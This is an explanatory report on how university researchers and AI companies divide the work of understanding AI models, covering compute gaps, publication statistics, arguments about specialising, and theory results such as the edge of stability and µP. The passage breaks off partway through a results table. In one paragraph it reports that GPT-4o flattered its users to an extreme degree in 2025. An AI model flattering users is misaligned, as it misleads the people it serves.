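# How academics and AI labs divide the work of understanding AI models

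## Why do academics and AI labs study different models?

Model-understanding science aims to explain how AI models learn, what they compute internally and why they behave as they do, rather than to make them perform better. Some researchers in the field work in university groups, which have modest budgets for compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Others work at labs, which in this report means the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The two communities mostly study different models, and they disagree about whether this makes sense.

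In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text and performed strikingly well. Researchers at first credited its contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption and not with the captions of other images. In 2023 more controlled experiments showed that the loss mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, argue that the delay mattered because in the meantime the field built on one recipe when it should have kept exploring others. People could use CLIP without knowing why it worked. Finding out meant training models again under controlled conditions, which takes compute even for researchers who aren't trying to build a better product.

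### Kinds of model and kinds of access

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. When the network processes an input, it produces intermediate values called activations. Someone with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs, while someone with white-box access can also read and change its parameters and activations. Black-box access is enough to discover that a model gets a certain class of sums wrong, but tracing the error to the computation that produces it requires white-box access. Such tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to explain a trained model's behaviour by identifying the internal features and computations behind it.

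Models also differ in size. A toy model is a network or mathematical setting that researchers deliberately make simple enough to understand completely. A small model is a working language or image model with perhaps a few billion parameters or fewer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The problem of transfer across scale is whether a result from small models also holds on much larger ones, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

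Access also depends on what the developer releases. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's product or interface. Anyone can download, run and inspect the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training. Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, is fully open, so researchers can study what data a Pythia model was trained on and when it learned a given ability. Few models are fully open. Most frontier models are closed, and open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to the October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

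### What a frontier training run takes

Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), hundreds of millions of dollars and a dedicated team of engineers, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. Less than a decade earlier, a handful of GPUs had been enough to train a language model. Training datasets have grown too, and leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) for over 100 days, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. Companies also own large private datasets, according to Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), and academics cannot buy these with university grants.

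Training large models takes engineers as well as chips. A large run spreads one model across thousands of chips, and engineers have to fix the ones that fail. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) describes running such clusters as a discipline of its own, whereas individuals or small teams do much of the PhD research in machine learning. Adam Gleave, who founded the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

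In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about the computing hardware they could use, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more had four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting machines in the cloud. This makes some sense, because a machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre chip, cost under $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Only 10% could use the H100, then the newest data-centre chip. Access varied widely. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs in a single machine, while a Swiss respondent expected a pool of 10,000 H100s for the country's universities.

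The sample is small and was recruited through word of mouth and social media, and 2024 is a long time ago in this field, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The order of magnitude is more reliable. Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long training would take on such hardware. They timed a few training steps for each combination of model and chip, tried many combinations of methods for saving memory and time, and extrapolated to a full run. Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. On four A100s, it would take 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best settings. Their estimates for five sizes of Pythia model, in days on four GPUs, are as follows.

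| Parameters | RTX 3090 (desktop) | A6000 (workstation) | A100 (data centre) | H100 (data centre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 410 million | 35 | 26 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 40 | 18 | 8 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 150 | 71 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 819 | 170 | 69 |

A patient academic group with good hardware can train a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, change one thing and train it again. But at 6.9 billion parameters, a single run on four A100s takes almost half a year, and a controlled comparison needs at least two.

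Training a frontier model takes far more compute than academics have. Running 100,000 GPUs for 100 days uses ten million GPU-days, roughly 140,000 times the 72 A100 GPU-days needed to train Pythia-1B, before allowing for the faster chips that labs use. This gap between the compute available to academics and to labs is called the compute divide. No plausible increase in a department's budget would close it, and most academics do not try. Only 17% of the survey's respondents trained models from scratch, all below one billion parameters, while 57% used their GPUs to analyse models.

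### How the divide opened

Universities used to build many of the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 machine learning models that were highly cited, historically important or an advance on the state of the art. They counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for models of its time. In the early 2010s, academic groups produced around 65% of the large-scale models. By the early 2020s their share was about 10%, and in 2022 industry-only teams produced around 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry alone made 16, academia alone made one, and collaborations and other organisations made the other six. The largest academically led model trained on unlabelled data was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Although it ran on supercomputers at a US national laboratory, it used less than 1% of the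 compute used for the largest industry model.

Academics may have moved away from large-scale training partly by choice, not only for lack of money. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, across 25 subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from academic-only teams. This is only a correlation, and they also mention a reason unrelated to money, which is that academics look for new insights and small improvements to a well-explored method offer few.

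Many academics then turned to studying models that companies had built and given away. Google released one such language model, BERT, in 2018. It suited academics because they could run it on their own machines and examine its internal workings. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, the number of papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, about 3% of the 2021 programme.

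Model-building has since become more lopsided. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, industry made 87, or 91.6%. Five came from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other organisations and one from academia. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that curates it by hand. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* sets out the current criteria, under which a model can qualify by costing over a million dollars to train or by having over a million monthly users. Companies meet these criteria far more easily than universities do, which biases the count towards industry. But Besiroglu and colleagues found the same trend using criteria that mentioned neither cost nor users, so this bias is not a reason to dismiss it.

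The models have also become harder to inspect, so academics who cannot afford to build one often cannot examine an existing one either. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, the most common form of release, and withheld the training code for 80. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

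### What each side publishes

Academics still wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% from industry, according to Stanford HAI. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to determine from citation records whether the two groups write different kinds of papers.

They took hundreds of thousands of papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 and looked up where each author worked at the time of publication. They used this to sort the teams into academic-only, industry-only and mixed, and then measured three things.

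- **Citation impact.** A paper counted as highly cited if it was in the top 10% of its year after five years. Among papers from 2015, those by industry-only teams were about 74% more likely to reach this mark than those by academic-only teams.
- **Novelty.** For each pair of venues in a paper's reference list, Liang and colleagues compared how often the pair occurs in the literature with how often it would occur by chance. A paper whose most unusual pairs are very unusual scores as atypical. In 2020 the median atypicality of academic-only papers was 2.8 times that of industry-only papers.
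- **State-of-the-art models.** In a separate set of 173 notable language and vision models, industry teams accounted for 25 in 2022 and academic teams for two.

So industry had the citations and the best-performing models, and academics had the unusual combinations of ideas. One might hope that mixed teams would get both. They did collect the most citations, but they were also larger and more senior, and both of those things attract citations anyway. Once Liang and colleagues controlled for team size, seniority, year and field, the lead of mixed teams over industry-only teams shrank from 0.225 to 0.142 on a logarithmic scale of citations. (One passage of the paper has the advantage going away entirely, which its own regression table does not bear out.)

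Liang and colleagues conclude that mixed teams behave like industry teams on novelty, but their regression places mixed teams between academic and industry teams, somewhat nearer to the academics. The important factor seems to be who leads. Mixed papers whose first and last authors worked in industry were the most cited, while those with academics in both positions were less cited but more novel. Houssard reached a compatible result from a sample of papers with published code. Academic-only work still dominates the literature, while mixed teams lean towards industry's questions and practices and do better with their papers and code.

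We can learn rather little about understanding from this, because citations measure attention, and people cite what they use. One of the highly cited papers that Liang and colleagues single out introduced Adam, which became one of the most common methods for training networks. Researchers cited it as a tool, whether or not anyone could explain the networks it trained. Their example of a highly atypical paper applies Bayesian statistics to chest X-rays, an unusual combination of fields, but it doesn't explain how a model works. And a citation to the CLIP paper counts the same whether the citing researcher accepted the mistaken account of its success or only wanted to use the model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss novelty in the ordinary sense, and that most industry researchers trained in academia first, so credit for their work is hard to divide between the two.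 The papers they studied also stop in 2020, before the present generation of models, and cover all of AI, of which model-understanding science is a small part.

Judging the division of labour therefore means looking at what each kind of work has explained. But many researchers already feel they must join industry to work on state-of-the-art models, according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. He told Transformer that for some, "the work you're doing is less relevant if you don't have model access". Transformer also reports that access varies inside the companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do.

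Some argue that academics should specialise in theory, controlled small-scale experiments and independent verification (checking a lab's claims without being employed or directed by that lab), and leave the analysis of the largest models to the labs. Others argue that academics would then have little to say about the systems that matter, and that they should seek access to those systems.

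## Why might academics leave frontier-scale analysis to the labs?

One claim in the case for specialising is that academics can contribute to the science of understanding models without frontier compute. A much stronger claim is that they should not attempt frontier work at all, because their time is more useful elsewhere. It is easy to argue only for the first claim and then treat the second as established.

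It is hard to find anyone who argues outright that academics should leave frontier-scale analysis to the labs. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) report that AAAI, a leading AI conference, held a debate that year on a similar motion, that academics should focus on problems "not of immediate interest to industry". Conferences choose motions that people will disagree about, so the debate is little evidence of how many researchers held the view. The motion also divides problems by commercial interest, not by scale. Academics could follow it and still study how frontier models handle minority dialects, if no company were interested in that question.

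In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked a panel of researchers, "Are academics screwed?" Kyunghyun Cho of New York University answered "No." Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam thought that perhaps "the engineering related to scaling is best left to industry", which is closer to the strong claim. But Welling was talking about building large models, not analysing them. Much of the case for specialising has the same gap. It gives academics good reasons to do other things, but we have to ask how far each reason also counts against studying frontier models.

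### Cost

In *Choose Your Weapon*, Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis (2023), professors who study AI in video games, give the cost of an experiment in which OpenAI trained an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. Training took nine days on 720 GPUs and cost a few hundred thousand dollars. That understates the full expense, because months or years of failed prototypes usually precede a success. They also explain why large projects are a poor fit for academic careers. PhD students need several first-author papers within a few years, while a large project can occupy a whole team for that long and has only one first author.

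These training costs are a good reason for academics not to train frontier models, but cost is a much weaker reason not to analyse them, because analysing a model that someone else has trained is much cheaper. Togelius and Yannakakis recommend such analysis to academics who cannot compete at training. By 2025 researchers could examine the internals of Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, without owning the hardware to run it, because the developers of the nnsight software library hosted it for them. The main obstacle to analysing a closed model is permission.

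Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a weak form of the cost argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He calls interpretability a "natural fit" for academic and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and many parts of it don't need huge computational resources. For example, beginners in mechanistic interpretability commonly practise on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that runs in a free online notebook.

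Amodei is an interested party. In the same essay, he says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage and is investing in interpretability startups, and he advertises jobs on its interpretability team. Academics who took his advice would train people Anthropic could hire and publish methods it could use for free. That doesn't make him wrong, and anyone with a GPU can check his claims about compute. But he never tells academics to avoid large models, and some of the most striking results in his essay come from one, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic found over 30 million features (internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts) in it, and Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Academics cannot look for the rest of Claude 3 Sonnet's features themselves because the model is closed.

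Academics would also benefit if cheap experiments were enough. In *Position*, the statistician Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), who says openly that he wants a fairer field, gives the most careful argument that they often are. He thinks a researcher should start from an idea about how models work, derive a "signature" (a pattern modern models should show if the idea is right) and design the cheapest experiment that could detect it.

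Diaz-Rodriguez gives a hypothetical example about attention, the component that a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Analysis of a single attention layer suggests that longer inputs bias the model towards their dominant topic. If so, the text a model generates should resemble its prompt more closely as the prompt gets longer. To test this, a researcher gives several older open-weight models passages of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 private documents. The researcher also gives the passages to a simpler network without attention, which should not show the trend. A reviewer then asks why the researcher did not test GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that if the trend is clear at 200 tokens, a larger experiment would cost more and reveal nothing further about the mechanism.

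This is a fair reply as long as the claim is narrow. But people now give frontier models whole books, and an experiment that stops at 200 tokens doesn't show whether the trend continues for another hundred thousand. Some claims are about frontier scale, and Diaz-Rodriguez accepts this limit. He asks reviewers not to demand larger models "when the claim is not about that regime".

### Long time horizons

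Universities can wait longer for results than companies can. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University told Goldblum and colleagues that universities suit open-ended research that would be hard to "sell" to an industry manager. Togelius and Yannakakis add that academics can risk trying things that shouldn't work. Deep learning exists because some researchers kept working on neural networks despite good theoretical reasons to expect failure.

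Theory is the most obvious subject for this kind of patience. Preetum Nakkiran, a researcher at Apple, told Goldblum and colleagues that a rich theory of deep learning will almost certainly be useful eventually, but that trying too hard to be useful in the meantime distracts from the science. In August 2025 the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts gave similar advice in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for a meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability startup, had organised. He urged the field to "double down on really deep theoretical work". But he was addressing everyone in interpretability, including the labs, and did not propose that academics work on theory and leave the large models to others. He also warned against choosing only toy problems in the hope that someone else will apply the methods to something important.

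Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter its users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. Potts says that if it had, he would have found the case for interpretability as a safety tool convincing. A researcher who wants to supply that kind of evidence needs to work on models that people use.

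The argument from patience has two further weaknesses. First, universities often don't support patient work, as Togelius and Yannakakis concede when they complain that grants reward safe, incremental projects on popular topics. Second, the work may take too long. Amodei would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten years, but in 2025 he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. People who share his sense of urgency will probably think a theory that matures in the 2040s would come too late.

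Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University gave Goldblum and colleagues the precedent of web search. Before Google, the most exciting work on search took place in universities. Then industry took over, and the academics who stayed in the area kept up a public body of work that "lagged grotesquely far behind the vanguard of industry". Lipton thinks this was fine, because other academics moved on to exciting subjects such as neural networks. It may have been fine for academics, but if the aim is for the public to understand a technology, a public literature that far behind is a poor outcome, and the precedent counts against leaving the subject to companies.

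### Freedom to publish unwelcome results

Companies answer to shareholders and avoid research that could make them look bad. Togelius and Yannakakis therefore advise academics who can't do research that is beyond companies' abilities to "do the research they wouldn't do". Togelius helped build a writing assistant that completes sentences in the style of Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd erotic satire, to question the "neutral" English that such tools normally assume. He and Yannakakis guess that Amazon or Google would not have approved the work for publication.

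The more serious worry is safety. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate research concentrates on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. It also reports evidence of pressure inside companies to scale back activities that might slow the development or release of more powerful models.

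Academics who work with a lab can lose some of their freedom to publish. Togelius and Yannakakis say the results of these partnerships are sometimes astonishing, but note that the partners cannot always publish what they produce. An academic who values independence might reasonably prefer small models that nobody else controls. But the results a lab would least like to publish are likely to be about its own products, so freedom to publish is a good reason to have academics in the field and, if anything, a reason for them to study frontier models.

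### Breadth of disciplines

Academics can easily work with psychologists, physicists and linguists at their own university. Togelius and Yannakakis report that one of them had recently met an anthropologist and an analytical chemist in a corridor and started planning projects with both. Welling also sees this as an advantage of universities, but his example is the use of AI in the natural sciences, which needs chemists and biologists for reasons unrelated to understanding AI models. More relevantly, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Goldblum and colleagues that she wants AI researchers to work with developmental psychologists and experts on animal cognition, who are used to designing controlled experiments on minds that cannot reliably explain themselves.

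Labs can hire specialists from other fields. Amodei encourages neuroscientists to move into interpretability and mentions Anthropic's vacancies. But no company is likely to employ a whole university's range of specialists, and Besiroglu and colleagues also count diversity among the strengths of academic research. This advantage doesn't depend on the size of the model, since a developmental psychologist can test a frontier model with only black-box access.

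### Comparative advantage

The best argument for the strong claim comes from the economic idea of comparative advantage. A person or organisation has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do to perform it, even if it is worse at the task than everyone else.

As an invented example, suppose that in a month a lab can complete either 10 studies of frontier models or 20 of small ones, while an academic group can complete either 1 frontier study or 10 small ones. The lab can do more of both kinds, but it gives up only two small studies for each frontier study, while the group gives up ten. If both divide their time equally, together they complete 5.5 frontier studies and 15 small ones a month. If the group switches entirely to small studies and the lab moves a twentieth of its time from small studies to frontier ones, they still complete 5.5 frontier studies, but the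 number of small ones rises to 19.

| | Lab | Academic group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split their time | 5 frontier, 10 small | 0.5 frontier, 5 small | 5.5 frontier, 15 small |
| Group does only small studies | 5.5 frontier, 9 small | 10 small | 5.5 frontier, 19 small |

The pair complete four more small studies a month without giving up any frontier studies or working longer. It is realistic for the lab to do both kinds. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, industry groups' papers at NeurIPS reported hardware only about five times as powerful as that of other groups, so much of what companies publish must be fairly small work too.

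The example assumes that the group could study a frontier model. Most groups cannot do studies that require white-box access to a closed model, so they leave that work to the labs whether or not they agree with the argument for specialising.

### When the gain shrinks

Researchers gain from specialising only if they exchange results, just as countries gain only if they trade. Suppose that the lab publishes all its small studies but withholds some or all of its frontier studies, and that we count only what becomes public. To compare the totals, we treat one frontier study as worth ten small ones, because the group gives up ten small studies to do one frontier study.

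| Frontier studies the lab publishes | Public total if both split their time | Public total if the group specialises | Net gain, in small studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.5 frontier, 15 small | 5.5 frontier, 19 small | 4 |
| Half | 3 frontier, 15 small | 2.75 frontier, 19 small | 1.5 |
| None | 0.5 frontier, 15 small | 0 frontier, 19 small | −1 |

If a frontier study is worth only five small ones, the gain still falls from 4 to 1.5 as the lab goes from publishing everything to publishing nothing. With nothing published, the gain would become a loss only if a frontier study were worth more than eight small ones. Real labs are also unlikely to withhold results at random. If they mostly withhold embarrassing ones, these totals understate the public's loss.

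Academics also need information from the labs, or they will not know which small studies are worth doing. Although Nakkiran is patient about when theory becomes useful, he thinks scientists should be "very aware" of developments in practice, because a theory must eventually account for them. This awareness seems patchy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about AI systems that automate AI research. All the participants from frontier companies engaged actively with the idea and said their colleagues discussed it regularly, while one participant called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia". Another said that people inside the labs had watched earlier sceptical arguments turn out to be false. But people who are already convinced may be more likely to join a lab, as some of the lab participants admitted, so it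 is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better evidence.

The case for small studies also depends on whether their findings hold for large models. If only one finding in four holds for frontier models, four extra small studies would yield about one finding that applies to them.

Finally, the group must be able to trust the lab's frontier studies, since it no longer does any of its own. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Ahmed and Wahed cite a 2018 finding that industry AI research was less reproducible than academic research. In the worked example, every frontier study is equally valuable, whoever does it. But by specialising, the group gives up the half-study a month it does when both sides split their time. That half-study is the only frontier work the lab does not control,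 so it may be worth far more than its share of the total.

### Are academics better at well-defined problems?

*The role of academia in AI Safety* (PabloAMC, 2022), a March post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that AI safety should become a respected academic field. In a reply, Jaime Sevilla proposed a division of labour, suggesting that the forum's community would be better at choosing the right problems and funding work on them, while academics would be better at solving problems that someone had already defined well enough.

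Steven Byrnes doubted this. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, and that a disproportionate share of the progress had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sevilla answered that this was "not entirely fair", because the most important advances in interpretability more broadly had come from universities. He mentioned SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output.

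They were partly talking about different things. SHAP and LIME do not identify the computations inside a network, so they are not a counterexample to what Byrnes said about mechanistic interpretability. They may also be poor examples of useful interpretability methods. Lipton told Goldblum and colleagues that tests of whether interpretability methods help people in realistic settings had overwhelmingly negative results, and that companies often cite SHAP or LIME to placate customers.

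But Byrnes's example shows only that labs made more progress, which doesn't refute a claim about comparative advantage. In the invented example, the lab also completes twice as many small studies as the group. Comparative advantage depends on how much each side gives up, which a tally of past successes doesn't measure. The tally also depends on who tried. Sevilla thought part of the problem was persuading academics to engage at all. Three years later, Amodei complained of cultural resistance to mechanistic interpretability in universities, citing reports that a major conference had rejected a popular workshop for weak reasons.

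Simon Skade, another participant, thought there was a more basic problem: academics have to publish, so they pick problems that current systems let them finish quickly and leave the core difficulties unexamined. If Skade is right, academics' skill at well-defined problems partly reflects a habit of avoiding poorly defined ones. Byrnes preferred to decide case by case whether research belonged in a university, a company or a nonprofit, or with an independent researcher, depending on the person and the project. PabloAMC agreed.

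## What can theory explain about large models?

Theory needs little compute and no lab's permission, so it looks like the safest subject for academics to specialise in. But if theory explains only networks that nobody uses, academics who choose it will have little to say about frontier models.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that theory can do more. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Eleven of the paper's 14 authors work at universities, and the other three at nonprofit research institutes. None gives a lab as an affiliation, although Simon also has a post at Imbue, a smaller AI company that paid for the retreat where the project began. The paper promotes its authors' own field, so its forecasts deserve some caution, but other researchers can check most of the results it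 relies on.

### Learning mechanics

Training starts with random parameters and a measure of error called the loss. In gradient descent, the simplest training method, a computer calculates the direction of change in the parameters that would reduce the loss fastest, moves them a short way in that direction, and repeats. The step size, also called the learning rate, controls how far the parameters move each time.

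Simon and colleagues compare training a neural network to the motion of an object under forces. The network moves through the space of possible parameter values, and gradients take the place of forces. They want a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", that would cover the training process and the network's internal representations, final parameters and performance. It would mostly describe averages, much as physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. It should start from first principles and make numerical predictions that an experiment could refute. They claim only that parts of this theory exist so far.

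Theorists of deep learning have a great advantage over physicists because they know the equations of motion, which people wrote. They can also record every parameter at every training step. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." This is true of a network that the theorist trains and mostly true of a fully open model, but not of a closed one.

They give five lines of evidence that a theory is coming. One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. One such network, the deep linear network, is a stack of layers without the nonlinear steps that normally come between them. It can compute only very simple functions, but its training is still complicated. A 2014 analysis showed that it learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simpler functions first.

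Networks become easier to analyse if one imagines infinitely many neurons in each layer. Theorists found that such networks train in one of two ways, depending on how the designer scales the output. In "lazy" training, each parameter hardly moves and the network keeps the internal features it started with. In "rich" training, the features change to suit the data. Both kinds of training also occur in small networks. In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons moved until they lined up with those of the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons barely moved, although the loss still fell.

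The remaining three lines are closer to practice. Some overall measurements follow simple laws, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. Theorists have worked out how to adjust some hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training. Different networks also often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Language and vision models represent things more similarly as they improve, although recent work found that this depends on how one measures similarity.

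Some of this evidence, from solvable networks and infinite limits, is mathematics about systems that nobody deploys. The rest, the scaling laws and the similarities between networks, is mostly observations that still need explaining. Looking at particular results makes it easier to judge how much a theory can explain, and two of the best concern the learning rate.

### The edge of stability

Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature λ, so that L(x) = ½λx². Its minimum is at x = 0, so x is also the error. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent with step size η changes x to x − ηλx, which multiplies the error by (1 − ηλ). If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x jumps across the minimum and lands further from it each time.

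For example, if the curvature is 20, the critical step size is 0.1. At a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the error by −0.8, and after 20 steps about 1% of it is left. At 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps the error is 38 times its starting size.

A real network has at least thousands of parameters, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Theorists call the largest of these curvatures the sharpness. The traditional theory implied that gradient descent works because the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, where η is the learning rate.

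In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η. The parameters then began to swing across the valley, further each time, until the loss went up, as it would on a parabola. But training didn't collapse. The sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 2/η, while the loss kept falling over the long run, with many brief rises.

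In one test, they trained a network at a step size of 2/200 until it reached this state, with a sharpness of about 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300. They saw the same pattern in eleven networks trained on 5,000 small photographs, in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on text, and in standard image classifiers.

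Taking tiny steps avoids the edge but makes training impractically slow. In one image classifier, the sharpness would have climbed to about 2,228 if nothing had restrained it. Training with a step size small enough for that sharpness would have taken at least 16,622 steps. Cohen and colleagues trained the network in 329 steps with a step size of 0.16. Many proofs that gradient descent works assume a sharpness below 2/η, where η is the step size, so they don't apply to networks like this one at practical step sizes.

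The 2021 experiments didn't explain why the sharpness stops rising. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function that behaves the same way and proved why its sharpness ends up close to 2/η. Alex Damian and colleagues found a more general mechanism that same year. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) then used it to predict the whole course of training in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*.

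Suppose the parameters are swinging around some central point and are currently a distance x from it, in the most strongly curved direction, u. The gradient where they are is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇L is the gradient at the central point, S is the sharpness there and ∇S points in the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. The term xSu causes the swinging. It changes sign with x, so over a full swing it cancels out. The term ½x²∇S doesn't cancel, because x² is positive on both sides. Gradient descent always moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the network towards lower sharpness, and it pushes harder as the swings grow.

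When the sharpness passes 2/η, the swings grow, and large swings reduce the sharpness. Once it falls below 2/η, the swings die away and the sharpness can rise again. The traditional theory did not capture this feedback loop because it approximated the loss by a parabola, whose curvature never changes.

Following every swing is very hard, especially when the network is unstable in several directions at once. Cohen and colleagues average the swings out instead. With one unstable direction, the averaged path obeys

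dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where w stands for the parameters and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. They don't have to measure σ² in advance. Only one value keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so they can calculate it. A more general equation covers several unstable directions.

They tested this on several types of network, including a vision transformer trained on photographs. The real network stayed close to the predicted path for thousands of steps, whereas the usual approximation, which ignores the swings, drifted away. The calculated σ² also matched the size of the swings. The equation also shows that the learning rate sets both how fast the network moves and how sharp a region it can enter.

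This counts as an explanation because it supplies a mechanism and predicts numbers that the theorists did not put in. But labs train on small random batches of data rather than all of it at once, and in that case the sharpness doesn't always settle at a predictable value. The derivation is also informal, and its predictions get worse at high learning rates. Nobody has explained why the sharpness of realistic networks rises. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in small-batch training, so something like the edge of stability may well occur in frontier models, but the evidence comes from much smaller networks.

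The work fits well with the case for specialising. Most of the researchers were at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, and their experiments were feasible for a university group. But Amazon and Facebook helped fund the 2021 paper, and two of its authors also worked in industry.

### Maximal update parameterisation

Developers can try hundreds of learning rates on a small model but not on a very large one, so they would like to find the best rate for a small model and use it for a large one. This doesn't work when a network is set up in the usual way, because the best rate depends on the width, the number of neurons in each layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

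The reason lies in how neurons add up their inputs. Each neuron in a hidden layer, between the input and the output, sums the signals from all n neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by a parameter called a weight. At first the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. The usual set-up allows for this by making the starting weights smaller in wider networks. But training changes all n weights to push the sum in a particular direction, so the changes add up instead of cancelling, and their effect grows in proportion to n. At the same learning rate, a single training step therefore disturbs a wide network much more than a narrow one.

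Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve the problem, because some layers don't need a lower rate. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a language model's input, change by the same amount per step however wide the model is. A learning rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide model would leave the embeddings almost untrained.

Maximal update parameterisation, or µP, gives each kind of layer its own rule, so that a training step has about the same effect on every layer at any width. The rules depend on the training method. With Adam, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If a neuron has n inputs of about size 1, a step can then change its sum by about n times the learning rate. To keep that change the same at any width, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/n.

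Suppose that a learning rate of 0.001 works best with Adam at width 256. One training step can then change a hidden neuron's sum by about 256 × 0.001, or 0.26. At width 8,192, the same rate would allow a change of about 8.2. Because the network is 32 times as wide, µP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by 32, to about 0.00003, which brings the change back to about 0.26.

| Layer | Learning rate, usual set-up | Learning rate, µP | Variance of starting weights, usual set-up | Variance of starting weights, µP |
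|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | unchanged | divided by 32 | divided by 32 | divided by 32 |
| Output | unchanged | divided by 32 | divided by 32 | divided by 1,024 |

In transformers, µP also changes a scaling factor inside the attention layers. Theorists derived these rules by studying networks as their width goes to infinity. Under µP, an infinitely wide network still learns new features. Other scaling rules make the network unstable, stop it learning or leave it in the lazy state.

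Yang and colleagues then tested whether settings found on small models worked on larger ones.

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 211 million parameters | 15 million | as much as three trials at full size | about equal to the standard settings |
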